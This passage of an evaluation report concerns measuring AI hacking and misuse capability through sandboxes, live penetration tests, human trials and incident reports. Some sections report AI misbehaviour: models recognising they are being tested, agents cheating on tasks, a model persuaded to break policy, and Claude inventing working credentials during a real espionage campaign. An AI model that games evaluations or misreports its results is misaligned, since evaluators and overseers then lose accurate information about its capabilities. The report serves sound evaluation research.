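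Hiding a test from the agent is difficult. AISI reported in April 2026 that OpenClaw, an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes, had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its test environment. Evaluators can run matched tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, and look for models that fail easy tasks after passing harder ones of the same type. A difference in results between the matched versions is evidence of a problem, but finding none is weaker evidence that the score is sound, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Evaluators are less able to rule out this fault than any other in this sequence.

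### Reading transcripts at scale

Language models can search far more transcripts than people can, but their labels need checking. In the airline study, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Human reviewers had flagged 25, of which the models caught 23 and 24 respectively. The models can help narrow down what people should read, but about a third of their flags were false by the reviewers' standard. That standard is itself uncertain, because another team reviewed the same 50 tasks by hand and disagreed on nine.

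Evaluators then have to compare the labels with the outcomes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and cheats in 12. If all 12 cheating runs failed, cheating has not inflated the score. If nine of them succeeded, the agent succeeded without cheating in only 31 runs. Without the shortcut, its score would be between 31% and 40%, or higher if it could have succeeded honestly in some of the three cheating runs that failed.

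Transcripts also show differences that scores don't. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the airline tasks, but simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy. Similarly, two hacking agents could have the same success rate even if one set off far more alerts. *Log analysis* argues that reading a few transcripts closely is more valuable than spending the same money on more runs. That is plausible when nobody has read any transcripts yet, but the paper does not measure it.

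### Intervals for a few runs

Even a test without faults leaves uncertainty from chance. The simplest 95% interval for a success rate takes the observed rate and adds or subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It breaks down for small samples. For 12 successes in 12 runs the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval would run from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true success rate at which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of runs and z as 1.96, its limits are

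[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Agent and range | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | First Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 76% to 100% |

The improvement from three successes to six is, on its own, weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more in either direction would occur by chance about 37% of the time. AISI's average step counts and results on other tasks are needed to support the claim.

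These intervals account for variation between repeat runs on one range, but not for variation between networks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of all networks and always fails on the other half. If the evaluator builds one of the networks it can beat, the agent will succeed in 12 runs out of 12, or 1,000 out of 1,000, even though its success rate across all networks is 50%.

A less extreme case shows how to divide the runs. Let an agent's true success rate average 50% across networks, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between them. In squared proportions, the variance between networks is 0.09 and the average variance between runs on the same network is 0.16. With N networks and R runs on each, the standard error of the overall rate is

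√(0.09/N + 0.16/(N × R))

Twelve runs on one network give a standard error of 32 points, and a thousand runs only reduce it to 30. One run on each of 12 networks gives 14 points. Building 12 networks costs far more than running one 12 times, and Zero Energy took five months to build. Smaller networks, or variations on an existing one, may be a better use of the money than more runs, provided that the variations differ in ways that matter to an attacker.

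### Separating models from scenarios

In 1972, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out a general method for such problems, called generalizability theory. It splits the variance in scores into parts that come from the thing being tested, the test conditions, and interactions between them. In misuse evaluations, an interaction means that some models do better on particular scenarios than their overall ability would suggest. In the following invented example, each success rate averages so many runs that chance hardly affects it.

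| Model | Office network | Cloud service | Industrial plant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | 45% | 65% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| C | 55% | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Average | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

Model A is 15 points better than average, and the office network is 20 points easier than average. If nothing else mattered, A would succeed there 85% of the time (50 + 15 + 20). It succeeds 75% of the time, so the interaction is −10 points. The squares of all nine interactions add up to 600, and dividing by the four degrees of freedom gives an interaction variance of 150. The variance of the three model averages is 225. Each average covers only three scenarios, so 50 of this comes from interactions (150/3), which leaves 175 for the models. The same calculation for the scenarios gives 350 (400 − 50). Models therefore account for 26% of the total variance, scenarios for 52%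 and interactions for 22%.

How many scenarios an evaluator needs depends on the claim. For ranking models, a scenario that is equally hard for everyone does no damage, so only interactions count as error. The reliability of a ranking based on n scenarios is

175 / (175 + 150/n)

This is 0.54 for one scenario, 0.78 for three and 0.92 for ten. To estimate how often one model would succeed across all scenarios of these kinds, the evaluator must also include the variation in difficulty between scenarios. The standard error is then √((350 + 150)/n), or 22 percentage points for one scenario, 13 for three and 7 for ten. A test can therefore have enough scenarios to rank models but too few to forecast a success rate.

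Adding scenarios does not remove every source of error. Suppose the interaction between model and scaffold also has a variance of 100, and the evaluator uses only one scaffold. The reliability of a ranking could then never exceed 0.64 (175/275), even with unlimited scenarios. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that this interaction is an error only when the aim is to rank models regardless of scaffold. An attacker would want to know how well a particular model and scaffold work together, and the interaction is part of that performance.

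Evaluators can estimate the components in a pilot and then choose the design of the main evaluation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying the factors that will vary in actual use and calculating the expected error for different numbers of tasks, prompts and repeats. The pilot needs at least two runs of each model on each scenario, because evaluators can't separate the interaction between model and scenario from chance with only one (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026).

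Measured examples are scarce and small. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho ran four models on a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. Differences between models accounted for 75.0% of the variance in a score for operating safely, interactions between model and scenario for 22.2%, and differences between scenarios for 2.8%. Because each model ran only once in each scenario, the interaction figure includes chance, and two scenarios are far too few to estimate how much scenarios in general differ. The number of security flaws found is closer to a measure of hacking ability, and the two best models ranked in the opposite order on it in the two scenarios. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 flaws on the website and Claude Haiku found 7, but at the water plant Codex Mini found 2 of 10 and Haiku found 8.

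*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found larger interactions when it compared five models across four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 58.8% of the variance. In three alternative analyses, the estimated reliability of the models' ranking ranged from 0.00 to 0.58, and every interval included zero. Hacking scores may well be more consistent than these safety scores, because a generally stronger model should do better on most networks. Evaluators cannot say how much more consistent until they run the same models several times on many different networks.

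## Testing the same agents on live systems and with real people

More runs and scenarios make a sandbox score more reliable, but they can't show whether the score predicts what an agent can do outside the sandbox. To test that, evaluators need to run the same agents both in the sandbox and, with permission, against real targets, then compare the results.

### Permission and supervision

A matched test should change only the target and keep each agent's model, scaffold, prompt, safeguards and budget the same. Companies can update a model they host while a test is under way, so *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) recommends running comparisons in parallel or close together in time. The test also needs several agents of differing strength, because results from a single agent can show how far off its sandbox score was, but not whether agents with higher scores do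 better in reality.

Before agents are tested on a live system, its owner has to agree to what they may do. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested hacking agents on the computer science networks of a large research university. The university's policy on reporting vulnerabilities protected the testers, and the researchers gave each agent a list of permitted network addresses. The rules banned destroying data, overloading services and phishing. A researcher watched every session and could end it by stopping the agent, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. No agent went outside the permitted addresses.

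These precautions affect the result. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so an agent could succeed where a real intruder would have failed. The ban on phishing has the opposite effect, because it rules out one of the most common ways into real organisations.

Evaluators can estimate the effect of approvals by recording each one. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, but in 5 of those 8 the staff approved something they would otherwise have blocked. Without the approvals, its success rate would have been between 15%, if every block had ended the attempt, and 40%, if the agent had always found another way.

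### ARTEMIS on a university network

The university's network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, most of them running Unix-like operating systems. The university scanned it for vulnerabilities every month and had strict rules on patching. Lin and colleagues recruited ten penetration testers, professionals who break into systems on the owners' behalf to find weaknesses. Each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The agents and the professionals used the same type of virtual machine.

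The researchers tested five existing scaffolds, one with two models, and a new scaffold called ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among sub-agents that can run in parallel, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. When the supervisor signals that it has finished, the software summarises the work and starts a new session, so ARTEMIS can continue for many hours. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of supervising models with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours to match the professionals' time.

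Every valid finding earned points for technical complexity (TC) and severity (W):

score = Σ (TCᵢ + Wᵢ)

W is 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high severity, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informative finding. TC depends on two ratings from 1 to 10, D for how hard the flaw is to detect and E for how hard it is to exploit. TC equals D + E if the participant exploited the flaw, and D − 0.2E if the participant only confirmed it. For example, several participants logged in to server-management devices that still had their factory password. This flaw was critical, with D and E both 3, so exploiting it was worth 14 points and only confirming it 10.4.

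| Rank | Participant | Share of submissions that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3–6 | Four professionals | 100% | 65.0 to 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three professionals | 83% to 100% | 39.0 to 53.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two professionals | 75% to 100% | 25.4 to 26.4 |
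| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Three other scaffolds found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while exploring the network. ARTEMIS used some of the same models without any refusals, which suggests the refusals depended on the scaffold and its prompts.

The ranking depends partly on the scoring formula. On severity points alone, the overall winner and the professional in fourth place would have swapped places, while the mixed-model version of ARTEMIS would still have been second. The winner had also studied the network from outside before receiving a machine, so the winner's score reflects more preparation than the others. More than half of the GPT-5 version's points (28 of 53.2) came from two devices with factory passwords, which are serious weaknesses but not difficult to exploit.

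A simulated network might easily omit the graphical interfaces and old devices that revealed some of the agents' weaknesses and advantages relative to people. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control a Windows computer through a web page. ARTEMIS couldn't operate the graphical interface, so it reported minor faults in the same page and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old management device that none of the professionals got into, because modern browsers wouldn't load its outdated login page while the agents could connect from the command line.

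### Similar puzzle scores, different live results

Three of these agents also have scores on Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag tasks.

| Scaffold and model | Cybench | Live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 points |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 points |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 points |

With GPT-5 in both scaffolds, ARTEMIS and CyAgent differed by about one task on Cybench, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as CyAgent. The researchers think this is because ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep working, not because it adds hacking knowledge. A puzzle with one target and one answer requires little planning or persistence. CyAgent stopped work on the live network after less than two hours, so part of the gap is a difference in persistence. An evaluator with only the Cybench scores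 would have concluded that the choice of scaffold hardly mattered.

The two CyAgent versions also changed order, with Claude Sonnet 4 scoring lower than GPT-5 on Cybench but higher on the live network. This is much weaker evidence, because each agent attacked the network only once and the live scores differ by only 4.2 points. According to the formula and the published ratings, one of Claude Sonnet 4's four valid findings earned credit as an exploit. If the judges had counted that finding only as confirmed, Claude Sonnet 4's score would have dropped to 18.8, below GPT-5's 19.4. Claude Sonnet 4's Cybench score also comes from a public leaderboard rather than the researchers' own run.

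This comparison is not fully matched either, because Cybench is a set of unrelated puzzles, not a copy of the university's network, and it is scored by the share of puzzles solved, not by points for findings. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies of the environment that others can run. Researchers could then run the same agent against a copy and the original and score both the same way.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

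To learn why ARTEMIS had missed flaws that people found, Lin and colleagues chose four of them and ran the GPT-5 version again with five levels of hints, from a detailed description of the flaw down to the name of the machine. The agent had up to two hours for each flaw at each level.

The agent found every flaw at least once and succeeded in 8 of the 20 runs. It succeeded in 7 of 12 runs with the three more detailed levels, and in 1 of 8 with the two vaguest. The researchers conclude that its main difficulty was recognising where a weakness lay rather than exploiting it. In many of the failed runs, it reported a less important flaw on the same machine and stopped looking.

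The overall pattern supports this conclusion, but the individual results are unreliable because each combination ran only once. The agent found one flaw at the low hint level but missed it at the medium level, which is hard to explain except by chance. The paper's text and table also differ on which hints led the agent to the Windows computer. The table is probably right, because it matches the text's count of runs without a submission.

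The result suggests one reason why puzzle scores may overestimate real-world capability. A capture-the-flag task directs the agent to a particular program that contains a flaw. This is a strong hint that the agent doesn't get on a network of 8,000 machines, where it must first decide where to look.

### Measuring agreement

Before evaluators use matched results to correct a sandbox score, they should check whether the sandbox puts agents in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. The evaluator ranks the agents by sandbox score and again by live result, and then calculates

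ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between agent i's two ranks, and n is the number of agents. The formula assumes no ties. ρ is 1 when the two rankings are in the same order and −1 when they are in reverse order. For the three agents with Cybench scores, the ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, so ρ is 0.5. This is almost no evidence that the rankings agree, because ranking three agents at random would give a ρ of 0.5 or higher half the time.

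Robotics researchers often test robot-control software in simulation before trying it on a real robot, so they have developed other measures. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) proposed the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which measures how closely pairs of simulated and real scores follow a straight line.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out weaknesses in both measures. A simulator can rank every robot correctly and still have a low Pearson correlation if the relation is curved. The Pearson correlation is also unstable when all the robots perform about equally well in reality. Spearman's measure treats swapping two nearly equal robots as just as serious as confusing a good one with a bad one. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean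 maximum rank violation (MMRV):

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

If the simulator ranks robots i and j in the wrong order, vᵢⱼ is the difference between their real success rates. Otherwise it is zero. The score is the average of each robot's largest vᵢⱼ over all N robots, so lower is better.

The following invented example applies the measures to five hacking agents and two sandboxes. Sandbox 1 reverses the order of agents A and B, which are almost equally successful against real targets, while Sandbox 2 reverses the order of C and D, which differ greatly in their success against those targets.

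| Agent | Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 2 | Real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 42% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| D | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| E | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
| Pearson correlation | 0.95 | 0.71 | |
| MMRV | 0.8 points | 10 points | |

In Sandbox 1, the worst violation is 2 points for A, 2 for B and 0 for the rest, so the MMRV is 4/5, or 0.8. In Sandbox 2, C and D each have a worst violation of 25 points, so the MMRV is 50/5, or 10. Spearman's correlation is the same for both sandboxes, even though someone using Sandbox 2 to choose an agent could pick D over C and lose most of C's success rate.

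None of these measures shows whether sandbox scores are too high or too low overall. The agents average 58% in both sandboxes but 26% against real targets, and subtracting 30 points from every sandbox score above 30% would still leave it unclear how to treat agent E. A good correlation therefore supports a claim about which agent is stronger, but not a forecast of how often it will succeed.

### What matched tests of robots found

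Kadian and colleagues made a 3D scan of a laboratory room and tested nine navigation programs both in the scanned copy and on a real robot. They used three arrangements of obstacles, five routes through each and three trials per route, for a total of 810 simulated and real runs. With the simulator's original settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

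One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them. The programs had learned to use this to take shortcuts that were impossible for the real robot, which stopped when it touched something. The researchers tried different settings for sliding and for random errors in movement, and turning both off raised the correlation to 0.844. On a second measure, which also rewards short routes, the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 9 of 36 to 5.

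The improvement is encouraging because it came from correcting a specific flaw rather than from making the whole simulation more lifelike. But the researchers chose the best settings using the same nine programs and the same room they used to measure the correlation, so the correlation would probably be lower for new programs in another building.

A high correlation for one group of systems may not hold for another. *AutoEval* (2025) tested SIMPLER, the simulator that Li and colleagues had found to correlate strongly with reality. The simulator matched reality well on some tasks, but one control program did very badly in simulation on a task it usually completed on the real robot. *AutoEval* concludes that the simulator's accuracy depends on which program it tests. A cyber range could have the same problem if, for example, the lack of internet access hindered one agent more than another.

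Agreement on one outcome doesn't guarantee agreement on others either. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three robot-control programs in simulation and on a real arm, under four sets of conditions with 30 attempts in each. Simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.91 for task completion but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations, such as knocking over an object. The same kinds of accident happened in both settings, but at different rates. By analogy, a cyber range may correctly predict which hacking agent will reach its goal but not how many alerts the agent will set off, so evaluators would have to check each outcome separately.

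### Two other approaches to realistic targets

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test on a staging copy of the institute's research platform. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data, so agents could attack it without disrupting anyone's work. The agents began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

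This was the exercise in which one model found a five-step attack for less than £150. The models were also newer than those in the ARTEMIS study, and several found and exploited previously unknown critical flaws. AISI's engineers had not planted these flaws, so the test is good evidence that recent models can break through the protections of at least one working cloud system. AISI does not name the models or pair the results with their sandbox scores, so readers cannot calculate a correlation.

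In the same exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take on other identities and unexpected network traffic. Whether an attack on the same platform would be detected could therefore depend on which product the owner had bought. Reading the platform's source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers spent more time checking them than they spent on the other methods. A success count that excluded this labour would overstate how useful the agent was to someone without such expertise.

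Conde and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, propose a general method for scoring penetration-testing agents by valid findings instead of flags. Experts first list the target's known flaws. A language model then matches the agent's reports to the list, and an algorithm ensures that each flaw counts only once. Because nobody knows every flaw in a realistic system, experts periodically review the unmatched reports and add any real flaws to the list. Without this step, an agent would lose points for reporting a real flaw that the experts had not listed.

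The method also combines findings from repeated runs, as an attacker could by returning several times. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, combining three runs nearly doubled the share of known flaws found by a scaffold called Strix, and few of its reports were false. Another scaffold, PentAGI, accumulated so many false reports with the same model that its score fell on a measure that emphasises accuracy. A single run, like those in the ARTEMIS study, would not have revealed this difference.

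Despite the paper's title, its experiments used three deliberately vulnerable applications in isolated containers, with 108 known flaws between them, rather than live targets. For small samples, the researchers recommend reporting Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between runs, alongside a significance test. This advice needs some caution. In one comparison the test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058), but d was 2.2, which they describe as a large effect. With only three runs of each system, the uncertainty in d extends from roughly 0 to 4, so the comparison needs more runs to settle the question.

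### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers need human participants, ideally in a randomised trial, to measure what people could achieve with an AI system's help. Live tests of agents on networks don't measure this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and half, chosen at random, could also use leading language models with their safety filters off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

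Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, which 4 of the 77 people with language models completed (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that the models didn't help. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about three-quarters in the success rate to more than a doubling. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

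The intermediate results are more informative. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, though this difference could also be due to chance. The group with models got further on 21 of 22 recorded steps. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they added after seeing the results, and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is therefore a modest benefit, but the models may not have helped at all.

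Language models had by then outperformed experts on several written biology tests, but they did not give participants a large advantage in the laboratory. The models provided usable instructions for growing cells. However, chat records suggest that on a task that required choosing genetic material, they often gave wrong answers that novices could not easily recognise. Participants may also have asked poor questions, although all of them had received four hours of training in using the models.

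The trial shows that models can score high on tests and still have only a small effect on what people achieve. It provides little evidence about agents that act alone, because the models could not handle equipment or carry out the tasks themselves. Newer models might also give fewer wrong answers or need less skill from the user. But the same design would work equally well for measuring how much models help people hack.

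### Persuading people to give real money

Tests of influence and fraud need real people because a simulated audience may not respond as humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. In the last, which measured real donations to Save the Children, the human persuaders were 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who held 1,020 conversations. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money.

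A donation is a much better outcome measure than a simulated buyer's promise to pay, and better than a reported change of opinion, because the participant gives up something of value. The result is strong evidence that AI can use a text conversation to influence what people do, at least for a legitimate cause.

The study does not directly predict how well an agent would do in a scam or a covert campaign. Its participants had agreed to take part and hold a conversation, whereas most people ignore messages from strangers. If an AI raised three times as much per conversation as the canvassers but only a third as many people were willing to talk to it, it would raise no more in total. People may also be more suspicious of a scam than of an appeal for a well-known charity. Researchers could not ethically defraud people, but they could test some of these differences, for example by sending invitations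 for a real charity to people who had agreed to receive occasional messages.

An earlier experiment in the series shows how much a test's rules can affect the result. In conversations about political issues, AI changed opinions by 4.1 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters who had been coached to beat it. The AI replied almost immediately, and its messages were much longer than the debaters'. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, the advantage disappeared. An agent that had to pass as a person might need to keep to the same limits. It would then persuade each individual only about as well as an expert, although it could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

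The donation study compares AI with people, so it does not show whether tests with simulated donors would have predicted the result. Researchers could find out by having several models of differing ability appeal to simulated donors, ranking the models, and then repeating the appeals with real participants to see whether the ranking holds. They could also check whether the simulated donors reacted to long, fast replies as strongly as people did.

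## Using incidents and threat reports as outcome data

Authorised tests cannot defraud real people, and the defenders may know about them in advance. In real attacks, the defenders have no warning, the attackers want money or secrets, and the victims bear the losses. An October 2026 attack on the European Commission, for example, cut staff off for several days from the system that handles their salaries and leave, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*.

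Incident and threat reports give a biased sample of real attacks. An attack appears in them only if someone attempts it, the victim detects it, an investigator recognises that the attacker used AI, and the victim or investigator discloses it. Each step can filter out some kinds of attack more than others. For example, an agent that sets off many alerts is more likely to appear in a threat report than one that works quietly.

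### The missing denominator

If N is the number of attempts, s the share that succeed and k the share of successes that become known, then

known successes = N × s × k

Ten known successes could come from 100 attempts if 20% succeeded and half of those successes became known (100 × 0.2 × 0.5). They could also come from 5,000 attempts if 2% succeeded and a tenth of those successes became known (5,000 × 0.02 × 0.1). The agent is ten times as reliable in the first case, but the second has five times as many victims. It is plausible that only a tenth of successes would become known. This would happen if victims detected half of the successful attacks, investigators recognised AI use in half of those, and 40% of the recognised cases were made public.

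Adding the known failures doesn't solve the problem, because failures are even less likely than successes to become public. If one failure in 1,000 becomes known in the second case, the 4,900 failures add about five known cases. A researcher who counted all 15 known attacks would then calculate a success rate of 67% instead of 2%.

Evidence on how much goes unreported is patchy. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity leaders underreport cyber incidents to executives* (2025) reports a survey by the security vendor VikingCloud in which nearly half of security leaders admitted not telling their executives or board about material breaches. As a vendor, VikingCloud has an interest in such a finding, and the survey does not measure how many breaches reached the public. The European Commission detected the attack on it on 22 October and confirmed it publicly four weeks later, on the day Politico broke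 the story.

Researchers with two separate lists of victims can estimate how many are missing from both. If one list has 140 victims, the other has 60 and 20 appear on both, the first list contains a third of the victims on the second. If it also contains a third of all victims, the total is about 420. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make a victim more likely to appear on the other. Large organisations probably appear on both more often than small ones, in which case the true total would be higher than the estimate.

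A rise in reported attacks is also hard to interpret. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that Reuters surveyed 16 cyber security, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and many said breaches had risen by 30% to 100%. One firm, Sygnia, turned away as many victims in one day as it had from January to June. If firms count only the cases they accept, their figures stop rising once their staff are fully occupied. But UA.News' *Cybersecurity firms report surge in incidents in October 2026* (2026) reports that Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over the previous year, and that severe cases at Rapid7 were stable although its total rose by 41%.

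According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), Britain's NCSC said that the weaknesses attackers exploited that autumn were not new and that the AI tools gave them no capabilities beyond those of ordinary attackers. The attacks had, however, become faster, more persistent and cheaper. This suggests that the number of attempts rose more than the attackers' skill did, and a sandbox score would not predict an increase in attempts.

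### Campaigns where someone counted the attempts

In a few cases, investigators have found records of attempts as well as successes. CrowdStrike, a security company, traced an espionage campaign by a group it calls Vapor Panda to one installation of ARTEX, an open-source scaffold for hacking agents. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active in nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company counted about 140 as compromised, including those where it had only moderate confidence.

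The success rate is therefore about 4.5% or about 70%, depending on the standard of proof. Even a precise figure would apply only to this campaign, in which a human operator chose the targets and gave instructions at decision points. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator also supplied login keys from a 2022 file, so the agent did not have to gain access on its own.

In one of the campaign's intrusions, the agents that planned the work read about 1.4 billion tokens, while AISI limited Mythos Preview to 100 million per run on its cyber ranges. The two counts may treat repeated text differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some real attackers use far more computing power than evaluators allow.

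Reports of a second campaign show how attempted break-ins can be misreported as successful ones. In October 2026, attackers used ARTEX after compromising a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that they tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments and that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 as compromised, a success rate of about 7%, or more if Huntress missed some. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) also describes the 2,250 as attempted sign-ins. But Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), which covers the same FBI alert, states that the compromise "enabled access to" all of them. A researcher who relied on that wording would count about 14 times as many successes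 as Huntress identified.

Decoy computers offer another way to count attempts. Amazon's decoys recorded activity by ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Because Amazon owns the decoys, its count doesn't depend on victims noticing or disclosing attacks. But the decoys can't show how often the agents would succeed against a defended company, and they miss attackers who choose each target individually.

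### GTG-1002

A model's developer can also see failed attempts, because it has records of users' requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) uses such records to describe an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

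If a handful means five, the success rate is 17%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 34%. The interval treats the 30 targets as independent, although one group chose them all and attacked them with one scaffold. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it may have missed intrusions that the group completed by other means. It detected the campaign because of the group's sustained activity, which a smaller or slower operation might not have shown.

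Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. People also chose the targets and decided what to steal. The 80% to 90% figure is weak evidence of how well Claude would have done alone, because a few minutes of human judgement may have prevented a failure. An evaluator could test this by running Claude on the same cyber range with and without a person at those decision points.

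The model also made errors that a capture-the-flag score would barely reflect, since a false claim in a flag test counts as little more than a wrong answer. It claimed to have login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. ARTEMIS had a similar weakness on the university network.

The details are open to doubt. Anthropic doesn't name the victims or publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. It doesn't explain how it calculated the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic also sells AI and uses the case to argue that defenders should adopt it.

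Outside evidence supports the general claim more than the specific figures. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several independent cases in which commercial models carried out attack sequences over long campaigns. But iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that, as of October 2026, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group had seen no evidence of fully autonomous hacking. His remark was about ARTEX, but it also fits GTG-1002, since people approved the main steps.

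### AI's role in three attacks on governments

CrowdStrike found firm evidence of AI use when it investigated attacks on South Korean banks. Servers the attacker controlled contained an ARTEX installation that ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, along with records of Claude Code sessions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). Two of the financial firms reported breaches, one affecting 25,000 people and the other 40,000.

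Governments have published much less about three attacks on their own systems in late 2026. The evidence is strongest for the attack on the European Commission. A Commission spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed an "AI generated cyber campaign" using a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He did not name the tool, but an EU official told Politico it was ARTEX, and the EU's cyber security service had reported similar attacks that very probably involved ARTEX. The Commission has not explained how much of the attack the AI carried out.

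The public evidence that AI was used in November's attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is indirect. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack, citing the "speed and nature of the activity". Speed is some evidence, since a CrowdStrike executive said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. But ordinary attack scripts are fast too. Records of the attacker adapting to each new result would be more convincing, but the government has not published any.

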